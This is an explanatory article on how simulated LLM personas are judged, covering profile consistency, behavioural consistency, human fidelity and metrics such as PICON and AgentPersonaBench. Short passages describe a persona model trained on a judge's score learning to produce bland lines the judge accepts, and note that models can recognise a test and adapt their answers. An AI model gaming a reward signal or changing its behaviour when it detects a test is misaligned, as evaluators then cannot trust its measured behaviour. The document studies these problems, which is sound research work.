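# Profile consistency and behavioural consistency in judging simulated personas

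## What a simulated persona is and what makes it credible

A simulated persona is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, set up to act as a particular real or invented person, such as a customer with a complaint, a patient in therapy, or a respondent to a national survey. The model works from a written profile, which lists facts such as age and occupation, traits and values, and sometimes habits of interaction, such as giving strangers short answers.

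Researchers and companies use these personas where real people are slow, expensive or hard to recruit. How far anyone can rely on the results depends on how credible the persona is, and a persona can be credible in one respect but not in another. A model can recite every fact in its profile and still act unlike the person described, or act in character but get its own age wrong. Even a persona with neither fault may differ from the real people it stands for.

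### How a language model gets a persona

Most developers write the profile into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it produces anything. *How Far Are LLMs from Believable AI?* (Xiao, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) divides such a prompt into an instruction on how to play a person, the profile itself, and a description of the task. The instruction is needed because chat models tend, as a result of their training, to introduce themselves as language models, which is out of character. Profiles vary greatly in length. Those in that paper, which describe television characters, average 3,277 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a complete synthetic person with hundreds of attributes, so the other attributes can weaken any one trait's influence on what the model does.

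A profile can also specify directly how the persona should behave. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) built simulated patients for a psychotherapy course from behavioural principles, many of which experts had worked out while testing earlier versions. A description such as "careful with money" leaves the model to infer how such a person would behave in a shop, while a principle such as "always ask the price before agreeing" is close to a direct instruction.

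Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen examples. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned models on country-level results from global cultural surveys. The predicted spread of answers moved closer to the real one, even for questions and countries outside the training data. But this training teaches a model how a whole population answers, so the model still needs a profile to answer as a particular person.

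Developers add a memory to personas that have to last through days of simulated time. The best-known example is the small town of 25 characters in a sandbox game. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes how it worked. Each character started from a one-paragraph description. The system then stored the character's experiences as sentences, and before each new action it retrieved the records that scored highest on relevance, recency and importance. It also periodically condensed the records into more general conclusions ("reflections") and drew up plans, and stored both. This kind of profile keeps growing, so the persona has more facts it could contradict. Park and colleagues found that the most common errors included failing to retrieve the right memory and embellishing existing memories.

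### What people use them for

One large use of simulated personas is testing AI assistants. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) has different simulated users bring the same task to an assistant, across 806 tasks in areas such as health consultation, coding and travel planning. Each user follows a private card that the assistant never sees, so the assistant has to pick up the user's needs from the conversation. In five of the six areas, every version of a conversation continues from the same opening question and first reply, so later differences are more likely to come from the user. The benchmark scores the task result and the user's satisfaction, and audits the simulated user separately. This audit matters because if a simulated patient makes up a symptom halfway through, the assistant's score reflects the simulator's mistake.

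Teachers of counselling and psychotherapy use personas as practice partners. Louie and colleagues deployed 30 simulated patients with voices in a graduate course, where 25 students completed 171 practice sessions with them over five weeks. The trial compared ways of reviewing a session afterwards, so its results concern feedback and do not show how closely the simulated patients resembled real ones.

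Survey researchers use personas to test a questionnaire before fielding it. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) describes using such a pilot to check that questions produce varied answers, that the planned subgroups will be large enough to analyse, and that the wording is clear. The simulated answers inform the design but are not included in the final data. *Polypersona* (2025) likewise presents its survey model, which has fixed personal attributes, as a complement to real respondents. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report by a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, takes a similar position. It warns of particularly serious risks to validity when synthetic answers are used beyond clearly labelled pretesting, pilot work or exploratory diagnostics.

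### From believable characters to three separate questions

The words "credible" and "believable" came into this field from the arts. In *The role of emotion in believable agents* (1994), Joseph Bates, who led a project on interactive stories at Carnegie Mellon University, adopted the animators' notion of a believable character, one that gives an illusion of life and so lets the audience suspend its disbelief. Such a character need not be honest, reliable or realistic. In *Believable Agents* (1997), Bates's student Loyall illustrated the point about realism with the flying carpet in Disney's *Aladdin*, which has a definite personality but no face or limbs. Loyall put personality first among his requirements for believability and defined it as all the particular details of behaviour, thought and emotion that make up an individual. He wanted characters to change, but only in ways true to who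 they are, and he held that a momentary clash between voice and posture, for example, is enough to break the illusion. Part of the theory came from the psychologist Andrew Ortony. Bates cited his work on the structure of emotions, and Xiao and colleagues, who tested language models in 2023, cited him for the idea that users must be able to suspend disbelief.

Believability in this sense depends on how the audience responds, which is a suitable standard for a cartoon. Someone who wants to draw conclusions from a simulated customer has three narrower questions to ask.

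**Profile consistency** is agreement between what a persona says about itself and its profile. It helps show whether the persona can present the facts of a case accurately. In the health tasks of Deng and colleagues, the clinical facts are the same for every patient, so comparing patients is fair only if each simulated patient sticks to those facts.

**Behavioural consistency** means that a persona's choices and reactions in an interaction match those its profile implies, including changes that the situation warrants. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a vegan persona ordering a meal should choose no meat, whatever it has said about its diet. A developer needs this consistency before attributing a difference between two simulated users to their profiles. A teacher who assigns a student a guarded patient needs it too, so that the patient behaves guardedly.

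**Human fidelity** is agreement between simulated behaviour and the measured behaviour of real people. A simulation needs it to support any conclusion about those people, and neither profile consistency nor behavioural consistency can replace it. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey, and compared each respondent's answers to 15 attitude questions with the participant's own. The correlation was 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. Even a perfect copy would probably score below 1, since people who take the same survey twice do not always give the same answers, but these figures are still low. Suchecki and Florès conclude that such respondents can be used to pretest questionnaires and compare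 broad segments of a population, but not to stand in for individuals.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) recommends that scientific users test personas against answers from the people they represent, using only answers withheld from the model. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) adds that a design can adhere to its persona and still miss how one person's behaviour varies between situations.

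In practice, the benchmark for a simulated persona can be a human role-player instead of a real individual. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2026) compares simulated counselling clients with students who played clients from the same case studies. Explaining and clarifying the problem took up 59.07% of what the students wrote and 45.47% of what the simulated clients wrote, because the model disclosed the problems in its prompt more readily. Since the students were also acting, the comparison shows how the model differs from a human role-player, and real clients might differ from both. The model, Mixtral 8x7B, is also old by now.

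Papers use "consistency" to mean different things. Xiao and colleagues measure it by how correctly a persona answers questions about its profile. *EVAL4SIM* (Bao, Perez and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a stable and recognisable writing style. *The Situated Identity Test* (2026) uses "persona consistency" for behaviour compatible with a profile. A high consistency score therefore means little unless the reader knows what the persona had to do to get it.

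### One persona, four outcomes

A hypothetical example shows how the two kinds of consistency combine. The profile describes a 62-year-old retired nurse who is careful with money. The persona is buying a washing machine through a shop's chat assistant, which asks a little about her circumstances and then offers a more expensive model, an extended warranty and paid installation.

| | Her choices fit the profile | Her choices do not fit the profile |
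|---|---|---|
| **What she says about herself matches the profile** | She mentions that she is 62 and used to be a nurse. She asks what the warranty adds to the ordinary guarantee, declines it, and wants to know whether last year's model is cheaper. | She mentions that she is 62, used to be a nurse and has to watch her spending. She then takes the dearer model, the warranty and the installation without asking what any of them costs. |
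| **What she says about herself contradicts the profile** | She bargains over the price and declines the extras, but gives her age as 45 and her job as schoolteacher. | She is a schoolteacher of 45 and accepts everything the assistant offers. |

Both personas in the top row would pass a quiz about her biography. The one who buys everything might even make the better impression, because she mentions her thrift unprompted. A check of the final order would miss biographical errors, so both personas in the left-hand column would pass, including the one with the wrong age and job.

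The purpose of the test determines which fault does more damage. If the shop wants to know whether its assistant pushes extras on customers who don't want them, the persona who recites her facts and buys everything ruins the test, because her purchases make the assistant appear to have read her well. If the shop is testing whether the assistant remembers to offer pensioners a discount, the thrifty schoolteacher of 45 makes the result worthless.

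Filling in the behavioural half of the table also takes some judgement. A buyer who is careful with money would accept the shop's installation if it costs less than the plumber she would otherwise hire, so a persona that refused it by reflex would misrepresent the trait. Whoever runs the test has to decide beforehand what the profile implies in this shop at these prices.

The table does not cover human fidelity. The persona in the top left-hand corner passes both checks, but she may haggle over every purchase, while a real woman of the same description sometimes pays more because she is tired. This difference would show only in a comparison with records of what such women do.

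### The basic measuring tools

Many studies describe personality by the **Big Five**, five broad dimensions: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (the tendency towards anxiety and low mood). Each divides into narrower facets. Psychologists usually measure these dimensions with a **rating-scale questionnaire**, on which a person marks how far statements such as "I keep my things tidy" apply, often from 1 to 5. A persona's answers to such a questionnaire are its self-report, and whether a self-report predicts behaviour is a separate question.

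*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) combines several tools. The persona first answers 18 questionnaire items covering six facets. It does this five times, with the items in a different order each time, and the median becomes its self-reported score on each facet. It then chooses between courses of action in described scenarios and writes free answers to 18 further prompts. Both tasks yield scores on the same six facets, which can be compared with the self-report.

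**Correlation** measures how closely two such sets of scores rise and fall together. The usual version, Pearson's *r*, runs from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) to 1. It ignores differences in level, so if a persona rates itself 1, 2 and 3 on three facets and behaves at 3, 4 and 5, *r* is 1 even though its behaviour is two points higher every time. With only six facets, a single odd score can also change *r* a lot. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one set that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so the 0.28 that Suchecki and Florès found means about 8%.

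**Textual entailment** is the relation between two sentences when one follows from the other. Programs trained to recognise it label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and Bao and colleagues use one to compare lines from the profile with lines of dialogue. "I am a retired nurse" contradicts "my shift at the school starts at eight" and is neutral towards "I would like a white one". The method suits stated facts but is much less useful for detecting the shopper who buys everything, because "yes, add the warranty" doesn't plainly contradict a line about being careful with money.

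Researchers use an **LLM judge**, a language model that scores another model's output against a written rubric, for looser judgements. It can read a whole conversation in context, but Bao and colleagues note that its scores change with the wording of the prompt and can be systematically biased. The scores also depend on the rubric. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) uses one that covers both whether a character behaves naturally and whether its actions fit its traits, but combines them into a single "believability" score from 0 to 10. If the persona is a thrifty nurse, a character who talks naturally but spends freely could therefore get the same 6 as one who is thrifty but stilted.

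**Ablation** means removing one component of a system to see what changes. Park and colleagues interviewed their simulated townspeople with the full system, then cut off access to memory, reflection and planning in various combinations and compared the answers. Each component made the characters more believable.

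## Checking a persona against its declared profile

Profile consistency is easier to test than behavioural consistency because testers can compare the persona's statements with a written profile. Grounding scores for simulated patients apply the same idea to a clinical case record. But some methods called consistency checks compare the statements with what the persona said earlier, or with facts about the outside world. A persona can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another.

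### Contradiction labels and quizzes

The early checks relied on textual entailment. A classifier labels each pairing of a profile line with a line of dialogue, and the researcher counts the contradictions. *PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) lists several such papers from 2019 to 2021, beginning with one by Sean Welleck and colleagues.

Comparing each profile sentence with each line of conversation takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but most pairs come out neutral. A profile of 20 sentences and a conversation of 30 lines make 600 pairs, nearly all of them about unrelated subjects. A persona that talks only about the weather will contradict nothing, so a low count of contradictions can mean either that the persona kept to its profile or that it never discussed anything in it.

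SimulateBench, which Xiao and colleagues published in 2023, uses direct questions about the profile, so a persona gains nothing by leaving facts unmentioned. It has 8,400 multiple-choice questions about 65 characters, and a model's consistency score is the share it answers correctly. A robustness score reflects how much the results change when the researchers alter a detail of the profile, such as the character's age. However, each question names the fact it is about, and the model has the profile in its prompt, so the benchmark is close to a reading comprehension test. A persona can pick "retired nurse" from a list of options and still never draw on a nurse's experience in conversation.

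### Scoring every line of a conversation

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured persona consistency in open conversation. They had small language models play a chat partner with a life story, a student with a preferred way of learning, or a patient in therapy, while a second model played the other side. An LLM judge, Llama 3.1 70B, then scored the persona's lines on three metrics. In the formulas below, *P* is the prompt containing the profile, $r_1$ to $r_T$ are the persona's lines, and $J(x, y)$ is 1 if the judge finds text *y* consistent with text *x* and 0 if not.

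**Prompt-to-line consistency** is the share of lines that the judge accepts as consistent with the profile:

$$C_{\text{prompt-to-line}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

The score is the share of lines the judge accepts, so one bad line in ten gives 0.9. The judge reads each line without the rest of the conversation, so it misses some errors. In one of the paper's sample conversations, a persona named Ethan introduces himself as a search-and-rescue worker from the Pacific Northwest, although according to his profile he grew up in Wisconsin and works as a sustainability coordinator at a brewery. The judge rejects that line and the next one, about a rescue on a cliff. It accepts the following three, in which Ethan describes the work of his invented employer, because each of them alone sounds like someone who cares about nature and community. Ethan scores 0.6, even though all five lines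 are about a job that isn't in his profile.

Omissions are even harder to catch this way. Another sample persona is a student who, according to the profile, learns by proposing case studies. The student proposes none in five lines about Napoleon, yet scores 1.0. No single line contradicts the habit, so a reader would notice that it is missing only by reading the conversation as a whole.

**Line-to-line consistency** compares the persona's lines with its own earlier ones:

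$$C_{\text{line-to-line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\,\min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

Taking the minimum means a line gets 0 if it conflicts with even one earlier line. In practice, the judge reads the conversation so far and lists the persona's earlier lines that conflict with the new one. It does not receive the profile.

**Question-and-answer consistency** repeats the quiz during the conversation. The judge writes *K* multiple-choice questions from the profile (five in the experiments) with their correct answers $a_k$, and the persona answers them at successive points. Its answer to question *k* after turn *t* is $\hat{a}_{t,k}$:

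$$C_{\text{Q\&A}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k, \hat{a}_{t,k})$$

The test is meant to catch a change of belief that no single line reveals, as when a socially anxious patient gradually comes to like big parties. Under its definition, the answers follow from the dialogue, but the prompt that collects them also contains the profile, as in SimulateBench. A persona that has abandoned its character can therefore still look up the right answer.

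To check whether the judge's verdicts match human ones, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 30 people to rate 75 snippets of dialogue on a six-point scale, and counted ratings of 4 or more as "consistent". On prompt-to-line consistency, the judge agreed with people in 75% of cases for the chat partner, 90% for the student and 88% for the patient. On line-to-line consistency, agreement was 90% or more for all three, after rounding. On the question-and-answer metric, agreement ranged from 78% for the patient down to 50% for the chat partner, which is poor for a yes-or-no verdict.

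The annotators agreed with each other in only about 73% of cases. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was about 0.3. (These figures come from the paper's tables; its text gives lower ones, including a human kappa of 0.06.) So on the line-by-line metrics, the judge is about as reliable as another person would be, but people often disagree on these judgements.

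Single verdicts can also be badly wrong. One sample student likes to connect subjects and asks five questions linking Homer with Greek tragedy and philosophy. In its written explanations, the judge finds all five consistent with the profile, yet it labels three of them "contradicts", so the student scores 0.4. Such errors may average out when someone compares two models over hundreds of conversations, but they make an individual persona's score hard to trust.

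### Training a persona on its score

Because the metrics are automatic, they can also serve as a training signal. Reinforcement learning gives a model a numerical reward for its output and adjusts the model to make highly rewarded output more likely. Abdulhai and colleagues used the prompt-to-line score as the reward for Llama 3 8B. They compared the result with the original model and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example dialogues.

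| Role | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 |

The paper's headline result is a reduction in inconsistency of over 55%. Measured as the share of lines that the judge rejects, inconsistency fell further, by about 95% for the chat partner, 97% for the student and 72% for the patient. Reinforcement learning helped most where the examples had not helped. For the chat partner, supervised fine-tuning did equally well.

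The same judge supplied the training rewards and the final scores, which is a reason for caution. Training of this kind makes a model better at producing whatever the judge accepts, including bland lines. In another sample conversation, a persona described as a social-work student from Chicago scored a perfect 1.0 for restating, in five slightly different ways, that food brings people together. Abdulhai and colleagues report that human ratings of the fine-tuned models' dialogues support the improvement, but an independent test of their model, described below, gave a much less favourable result.

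### Agreement with the profile and agreement with oneself

The prompt-to-line and line-to-line scores can differ when a persona invents a fact. Deborah, one of the sample personas, has lived in West Virginia all her life. Her conversation partner talks about the parks and trails around Duluth. After two lines that fit her profile, Deborah copies the partner's sentence about Duluth word for word, as if it described her own life, and then repeats it twice. All three lines fail the comparison with her profile, so her prompt-to-line score is 0.4. But none of them conflicts with anything she said before, so comparing her lines with each other reveals no inconsistency.

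Suppose the thrifty nurse with the washing machine claims in her first line to be a retired schoolteacher and mentions her old school in each of the next four. Her prompt-to-line score is 0 out of 5 and her line-to-line score is 4 out of 4. If she instead returns to her profile in the fifth line and talks about her years as a nurse, her prompt-to-line score rises to 1 out of 5 and her line-to-line score falls to 3 out of 4. Anyone who looked only at the line-to-line score would prefer the persona that never returns to its profile.

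The averages show the same gap. Gemma 2B, playing the student, scored 0.51 against the profile and 0.93 against its own earlier lines. Llama 8B, playing the chat partner, scored 0.62 and 0.99. The gap remained with a bigger model in the therapy task, where Qwen3 32B scored 0.46 and 0.89 in a small sample.

Abdulhai and colleagues also found that as conversations with Llama and Mistral grew longer, agreement with the profile tended to fall while agreement between lines rose. They explain that lines which depart from the profile generally agree with each other, and conclude that the line-to-line score is less reliable on its own. One exception to the trend was Llama's chat partner, whose agreement with the profile rose from 0.49 in 10-line conversations to 0.71 in 60-line ones.

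Self-agreement still matters, because no profile contains everything. If the shop assistant asks the nurse which hospital she worked at and the profile doesn't mention one, she has to make up a name or decline to answer. After that, a judge can check that detail only against what she has already said.

### Interrogating a persona

Kim and colleagues' PICON system tests a persona's self-agreement much more rigorously than ordinary conversation does. They took the idea from a declassified 1954 CIA report on the Hungarian secret police's interrogation methods. The report describes asking logically connected follow-up questions, confronting people with outside facts, and making them retell their story. Even an elaborate false identity tends to fail under this treatment.

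An interview starts with ten standard questions on topics such as age, work and family. A language model then asks 40 more, each building on the persona's earlier answers. If the persona says it teaches at a university, for example, the next question may ask for the exact code of last semester's course. A second model picks out names and claims that a web search could verify, and the system asks the persona to confirm that the search found the right thing. The interview ends by repeating the ten opening questions. A third model then reads the record and gives three scores.

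**Internal consistency** combines the share of questions that the persona answers with substance ($S_{\text{coop}}$, or cooperativeness) and the share of its later answers that contradict nothing before them ($S_{\text{nc}}$):

$$\text{internal consistency} = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{S_{\text{coop}}} + \dfrac{1}{S_{\text{nc}}}}$$

The score is the harmonic mean of two numbers, which stays close to the lower one, so a persona cannot score highly by dodging every question. The evaluator considers all the earlier answers together, so it can find contradictions that don't appear in any pair of answers. For example, one persona made three statements that conflict only when taken together: it named its spouse, later reported that a person of that name had died in 2004, and later still dated the marriage to 2018.

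**External consistency** uses the same formula to combine how often the persona makes checkable claims (coverage) with how rarely web evidence refutes them. One persona cited a tour company's website at an unregistered domain. Another claimed a master's degree from a business school that does not offer it. **Retest consistency** is the share of the ten opening questions that the persona answers the same way the second time.

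Kim and colleagues interviewed ten personas from each of eight groups, and 63 real people under the same protocol. The personas from Character.ai, a commercial service, played real public figures. OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM are fine-tuned models; Abdulhai and colleagues trained Consistent LLM. The other five groups all use the same general model, Gemini 3 Flash, with a profile supplied to it. The last column gives results from a further test, in which the researchers wiped the conversation and asked the opening questions again in a new session.

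| Group | No contradiction | Cooperativeness | Internal | External | Retest | Retest in a new session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 | not tested |
| Nemotron Personas | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Character.ai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| DeepPersona | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
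| Descriptive Persona | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Twin 2K 500 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.59 |

No group matched the real people on all three scores combined, though some beat them on one. Character.ai scored higher on external consistency because its personas made many checkable claims, even though web evidence refuted more of them. On retest, real people lost marks for replies such as "I already answered that".

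The first two columns are more surprising. Five of the eight groups contradicted themselves less often than people did, but people still led on internal consistency because they answered the questions, while the personas often evaded them or gave irrelevant replies. PICON therefore partly measures willingness to talk. That is reasonable when a persona stands in for a survey respondent, but a persona whose profile describes a guarded patient should hold things back, and it would lose marks for doing so.

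Consistent LLM's near-perfect scores from the earlier judge did not carry over to an interview. Its answers rarely contradicted each other, which is close to what its training rewarded, but it gave a substantive answer to only a fifth of the questions and repeated only 14% of its own basic facts when asked again. Kim and colleagues take this, along with OpenCharacter's results, as a sign that fine-tuning for a persona doesn't guarantee consistency under questioning. The comparison with Gemini 3 Flash is not quite fair, because Consistent LLM is a small model trained on short exchanges in three settings.

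Within one session, a persona can pass the retest by copying its earlier answer, which is still in the conversation. A new session doesn't include that answer, so if the profile doesn't state how many children the persona has, the model may give it two in one session and none in the next. Such differences probably explain part of Descriptive Persona's drop from 0.98 to 0.82. The new session is the more relevant test for a developer who plans to run the same simulated customer many times.

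The amount of detail in the profile seems to matter too. In a small follow-up with one persona per group, Kim and colleagues kept each interview on one topic, such as the persona's education. Some personas stopped answering. Others kept talking, made up details that their profiles lacked, and later contradicted them. The personas from Nemotron and DeepPersona, which have broad structured profiles, did better.

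PICON does not use the persona's profile, so it can be applied to commercial services that keep their profiles secret. However, a persona defined as a nurse could present itself as a schoolteacher throughout the interview and still get full marks. An evaluator who has the profile should therefore also compare the interview with the profile. Some designs use the persona's self-report as the reference instead of the profile.

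### When a persona reports the wrong age

Age should be an easy fact to check. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which simulated users with structured profiles try out products, and one of its analyses compares the age band each persona reported with the band in its profile. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the profile in all 1,000 trials. GPT 5.5 matched it in 16.3% of trials and Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.9%, close to the 16.7% expected from random guessing.

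A fault in the data is at least as likely to explain these figures as two strong models ignoring their persona's age altogether. Looking up an age is trivial for models of this class, and the weakest of the three made no mistakes. In a separate experiment in the same paper, Opus 4.8 followed an assigned behaviour style in 366 of 400 trials, so it can evidently use a profile. Li and colleagues also report that in a meal-planning task, GPT 5.5's personas agreed with the intended list in only 43 of 370 cases. If a similar mix-up paired the answers about age with the wrong profiles, correct answers would look like guesses.

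The published numbers are not enough to determine which explanation is right. But either fault would ruin a comparison between age groups, and a single question about age is enough to reveal that something is wrong.

### Several lives behind one profile

A persona can pass every check so far, with answers that fit the profile, agree with each other and match what a web search finds. It may still answer differently from the person it is meant to simulate, because a profile is a summary and many different people can fit the same one.

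*The Situated Identity Test* illustrates this with two versions of a woman named Mara. Both are 30-year-old software engineers from Montana with the same education, hobbies and personality. One spent her twenties building robots in Seattle and has never been to Asia. The other worked on cryptography in Zurich and lived in Kyoto for three years. If someone asks Mara where she found the best matcha near Kyoto's Kamo River, a charming description of a tea shop fits the shared profile but is false for the Mara who has never been to Asia.

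The paper turns this into a small theorem. Take *m* people who share a profile, and a question on which no answer is right for more than one of them. A model that knows only the profile receives the same input whichever person it is playing, so its answers follow the same probabilities each time. Let $p_i$ be the probability that its answer is right for person *i*. Since an answer can be right for one person at most,

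$$p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_m \le 1$$

and the average probability of being right is at most 1/*m*. For the two Maras that is one half, however good the model is. The limit does not apply to questions that both women would answer alike, such as what they do for a living, or to a model that also has the relevant part of the life history. A longer profile helps only if it contains the fact in question.

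A pilot with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 used two pairs of invented life histories and ten questions whose answers differed between the members of a pair. Given only the profile, neither model gave the right person's answer to any question. With access to the histories, they scored between 87.5% and 100%. The profile-only models described the other person's life in at most 8.3% of cases. Nearly all their answers fitted neither history, a category that includes both "I don't know" and invented details. The pilot is tiny and the full benchmark of 10,000 questions is only planned, but the theorem does not depend on either.

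How much this matters depends on the use. A shop testing how its assistant treats a thrifty pensioner can use any persona that fits the description, but a researcher who wants the answers of one particular survey participant needs a persona that matches that person. Suchecki and Florès found a weak match between participants and their synthetic doubles, as one would expect when many different people share the same recorded attributes.

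A model can answer incorrectly about its persona even when it has the right history. When the pilot supplied exactly the evidence each question needed, GPT-5.6 Sol still confirmed under persistent questioning that its persona had attended a genetics symposium in Chicago, an event that appeared nowhere in that person's life.

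## Checking what a persona does when its traits go unmentioned

The checks in the previous section cover what a persona says about itself. The thrifty nurse who buys everything she is offered would pass most of them. Revealing her inconsistency requires a task in which thrift should determine what she buys. The task's wording also matters, because mentioning thrift makes the right choice much easier to find.

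### How a question gives the answer away

Suppose the profile says "careful with money" and a questionnaire asks how careful she is with money, from 1 to 5. The model can match one phrase to the other and answer 5, even if it can't predict how a careful person shops. The shop assistant's offer of three years' cover for £89 contains no matching phrase, so the model has to recognise that thrift is relevant and infer what a thrifty person would reply. It can fail at either step and still answer the questionnaire correctly every time.

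In an **unmentioned-trait task**, a trait in the profile should decide the choice, but neither the instructions nor the other party names that trait. The purpose of the test also has to stay hidden. Psychologists usually keep it from human participants, who might otherwise behave as they think the experimenter wants. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) points out that language models can also recognise a test, infer its purpose and adapt their answers.

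A good task must do more than avoid naming the trait. For *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) needed scenarios for several hundred pairs of opposite traits, such as joyful and miserable. They had a language model reject any scenario that failed to separate the two traits, mentioned either of them, or favoured one kind of response from the start. An offer of a useless warranty at an absurd price would fail for the last reason, because thrifty people and spendthrifts would both refuse it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a similar rule for questions about roles, which should test for the role subtly and never ask the model to play it.

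The profile can also give too strong a hint. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) tried to reproduce a published finding that people enter less false information when a form links to a privacy policy. When profiles were primed on security and privacy in general, at least 99 of 100 personas gave false information whether or not the link was there. When profiles were primed on the scenario itself, all 100 gave false information without the link and 21 did with it, close to the published result. On questions about attitudes, the general profiles did best and the scenario profiles worst. A profile that dwells on one subject can apparently make a persona act on it whatever the situation, and the profile that best reproduces people's attitudes may not best reproduce their behaviour.

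### The objection that answering is also behaviour

A sceptic could ask why an order in a mock shop should count for more than a questionnaire rating. Filling in a questionnaire is also something a persona does, both responses are text from the same model, and the order costs nobody any money.

A self-rating and a shopping task test a persona differently in two ways. The rating question names the trait, while the shop doesn't. The rating also commits the persona to less. A persona that rates itself 5 for thrift can still do almost anything in the shop without contradicting itself, since even thrifty people sometimes buy a warranty, whereas an order commits it to a specific choice. Someone testing the shop's assistant wants to study the order, so a rating is useful to them only if it predicts the order. Psychologists examine whether self-reports predict behaviour by comparing them with behavioural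 tasks.

A task's format doesn't in itself determine whether it tests an unmentioned trait. A written multiple-choice question tests whether a persona acts vegan without being reminded if it offers four dishes and doesn't mention diets. A live conversation no longer does this once the other party asks, "You're vegan, aren't you?"

### From a trait to an errand

Huang and colleagues built AgentPersonaBench, released in October 2026, entirely from unmentioned-trait tasks. It has 2,460 of them, covering 867 traits.

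The designers start with a trait, for example a vegan diet, and pair it with a contrast value that implies a different choice, such as a diet that includes meat. If both values would lead to the same choice, the task can't test the trait.

Next they sample a complete profile of a person who has the trait. The profiles come from Li and colleagues' MatrAIx project, which describes people by up to 1,290 attributes. To keep each synthetic person coherent, the sampling program chooses each attribute based on earlier ones. For instance, education depends on age, and anyone whose first language is English can speak English. The tested trait is one line among hundreds in the prompt.

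The designers then write an everyday errand in which the trait should matter and stage it on up to four "surfaces": a survey, a chat, a website and a desktop app. The profile is identical, character for character, on every surface. Finally, they write a checker that tests only what the persona did. Programs carry out 78.5% of the benchmark's 3,865 checks by reading selected options, submitted orders or saved files. An LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, handles the rest, where the evidence is free text.

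Luna, the judge, is also one of the models under test, so its scores deserve some suspicion. Huang and colleagues therefore compared models separately on each kind of check. GPT-6 Sol led GPT-6 Luna in both cases, by 17.7 points on tasks that only programs scored and by 11.4 points on tasks that only the judge scored.

### One dinner, ordered four ways

In the vegan example, the word "vegan" stays out of the task, and the persona has to go by what is in the food.

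| Surface | What the persona does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Answers three questions, each offering two plant-based dishes and two with meat | All three choices are plant-based |
| Chat | Asks an assistant for dinner ideas, while the assistant keeps suggesting animal products, such as just one salmon night | The LLM judge finds that the persona refused them throughout |
| Website | Orders from a mock restaurant | Every item in the order is plant-based |
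| Desktop app | Orders through a program called QuickBite, working from what is on the screen | Every item in the order is plant-based |

Someone who picks dishes at random has a two-in-four chance of a plant-based one on each survey question, so the chance of passing all three is

$$\left(\frac{2}{4}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{8} = 12.5\%$$

A model that guesses passes one survey in eight. If a model follows the profile in a share *k* of surveys and guesses in the rest, its pass rate is *k* + (1 − *k*)/8, so a pass rate of 85% means that it follows the profile about 83% of the time. With only one question per survey, guessing would succeed half the time, and the same pass rate would mean that the model follows the profile just 70% of the time.

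A vegan diet suits this kind of test unusually well because it rules out some dishes altogether, whereas a trait like the nurse's thrift leaves more to the designers' judgement.

### Keeping out hints and lucky guesses

Each candidate task goes through an automated audit and then a human review, both meant to check whether a model could pass without using the persona.

The automated audit searches everything shown to the model for the name of the trait and for signs of the right answer. The material can include a list of ingredients, which a real diner could also read, but not a label that marks a dish as the correct choice. The audit also tries strategies that ignore the content, such as always taking the first option, to make sure they fail. Finally, it runs the checker on made-up good, bad, partial and malformed results, because a faulty checker could pass a persona that returned nothing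 usable.

Reviewers look for problems that a program would miss, such as indirect hints and arbitrary thresholds. A file stating that somebody "never mentions alcohol" draws attention to alcohol, and a task may have to define a "terse" reply by a number of words (the benchmark allows 20). Reviewers also check that the wrong options are plausible. If the plant-based dish is also the cheapest, a model that chooses it to save money will appear to be following a vegan persona.

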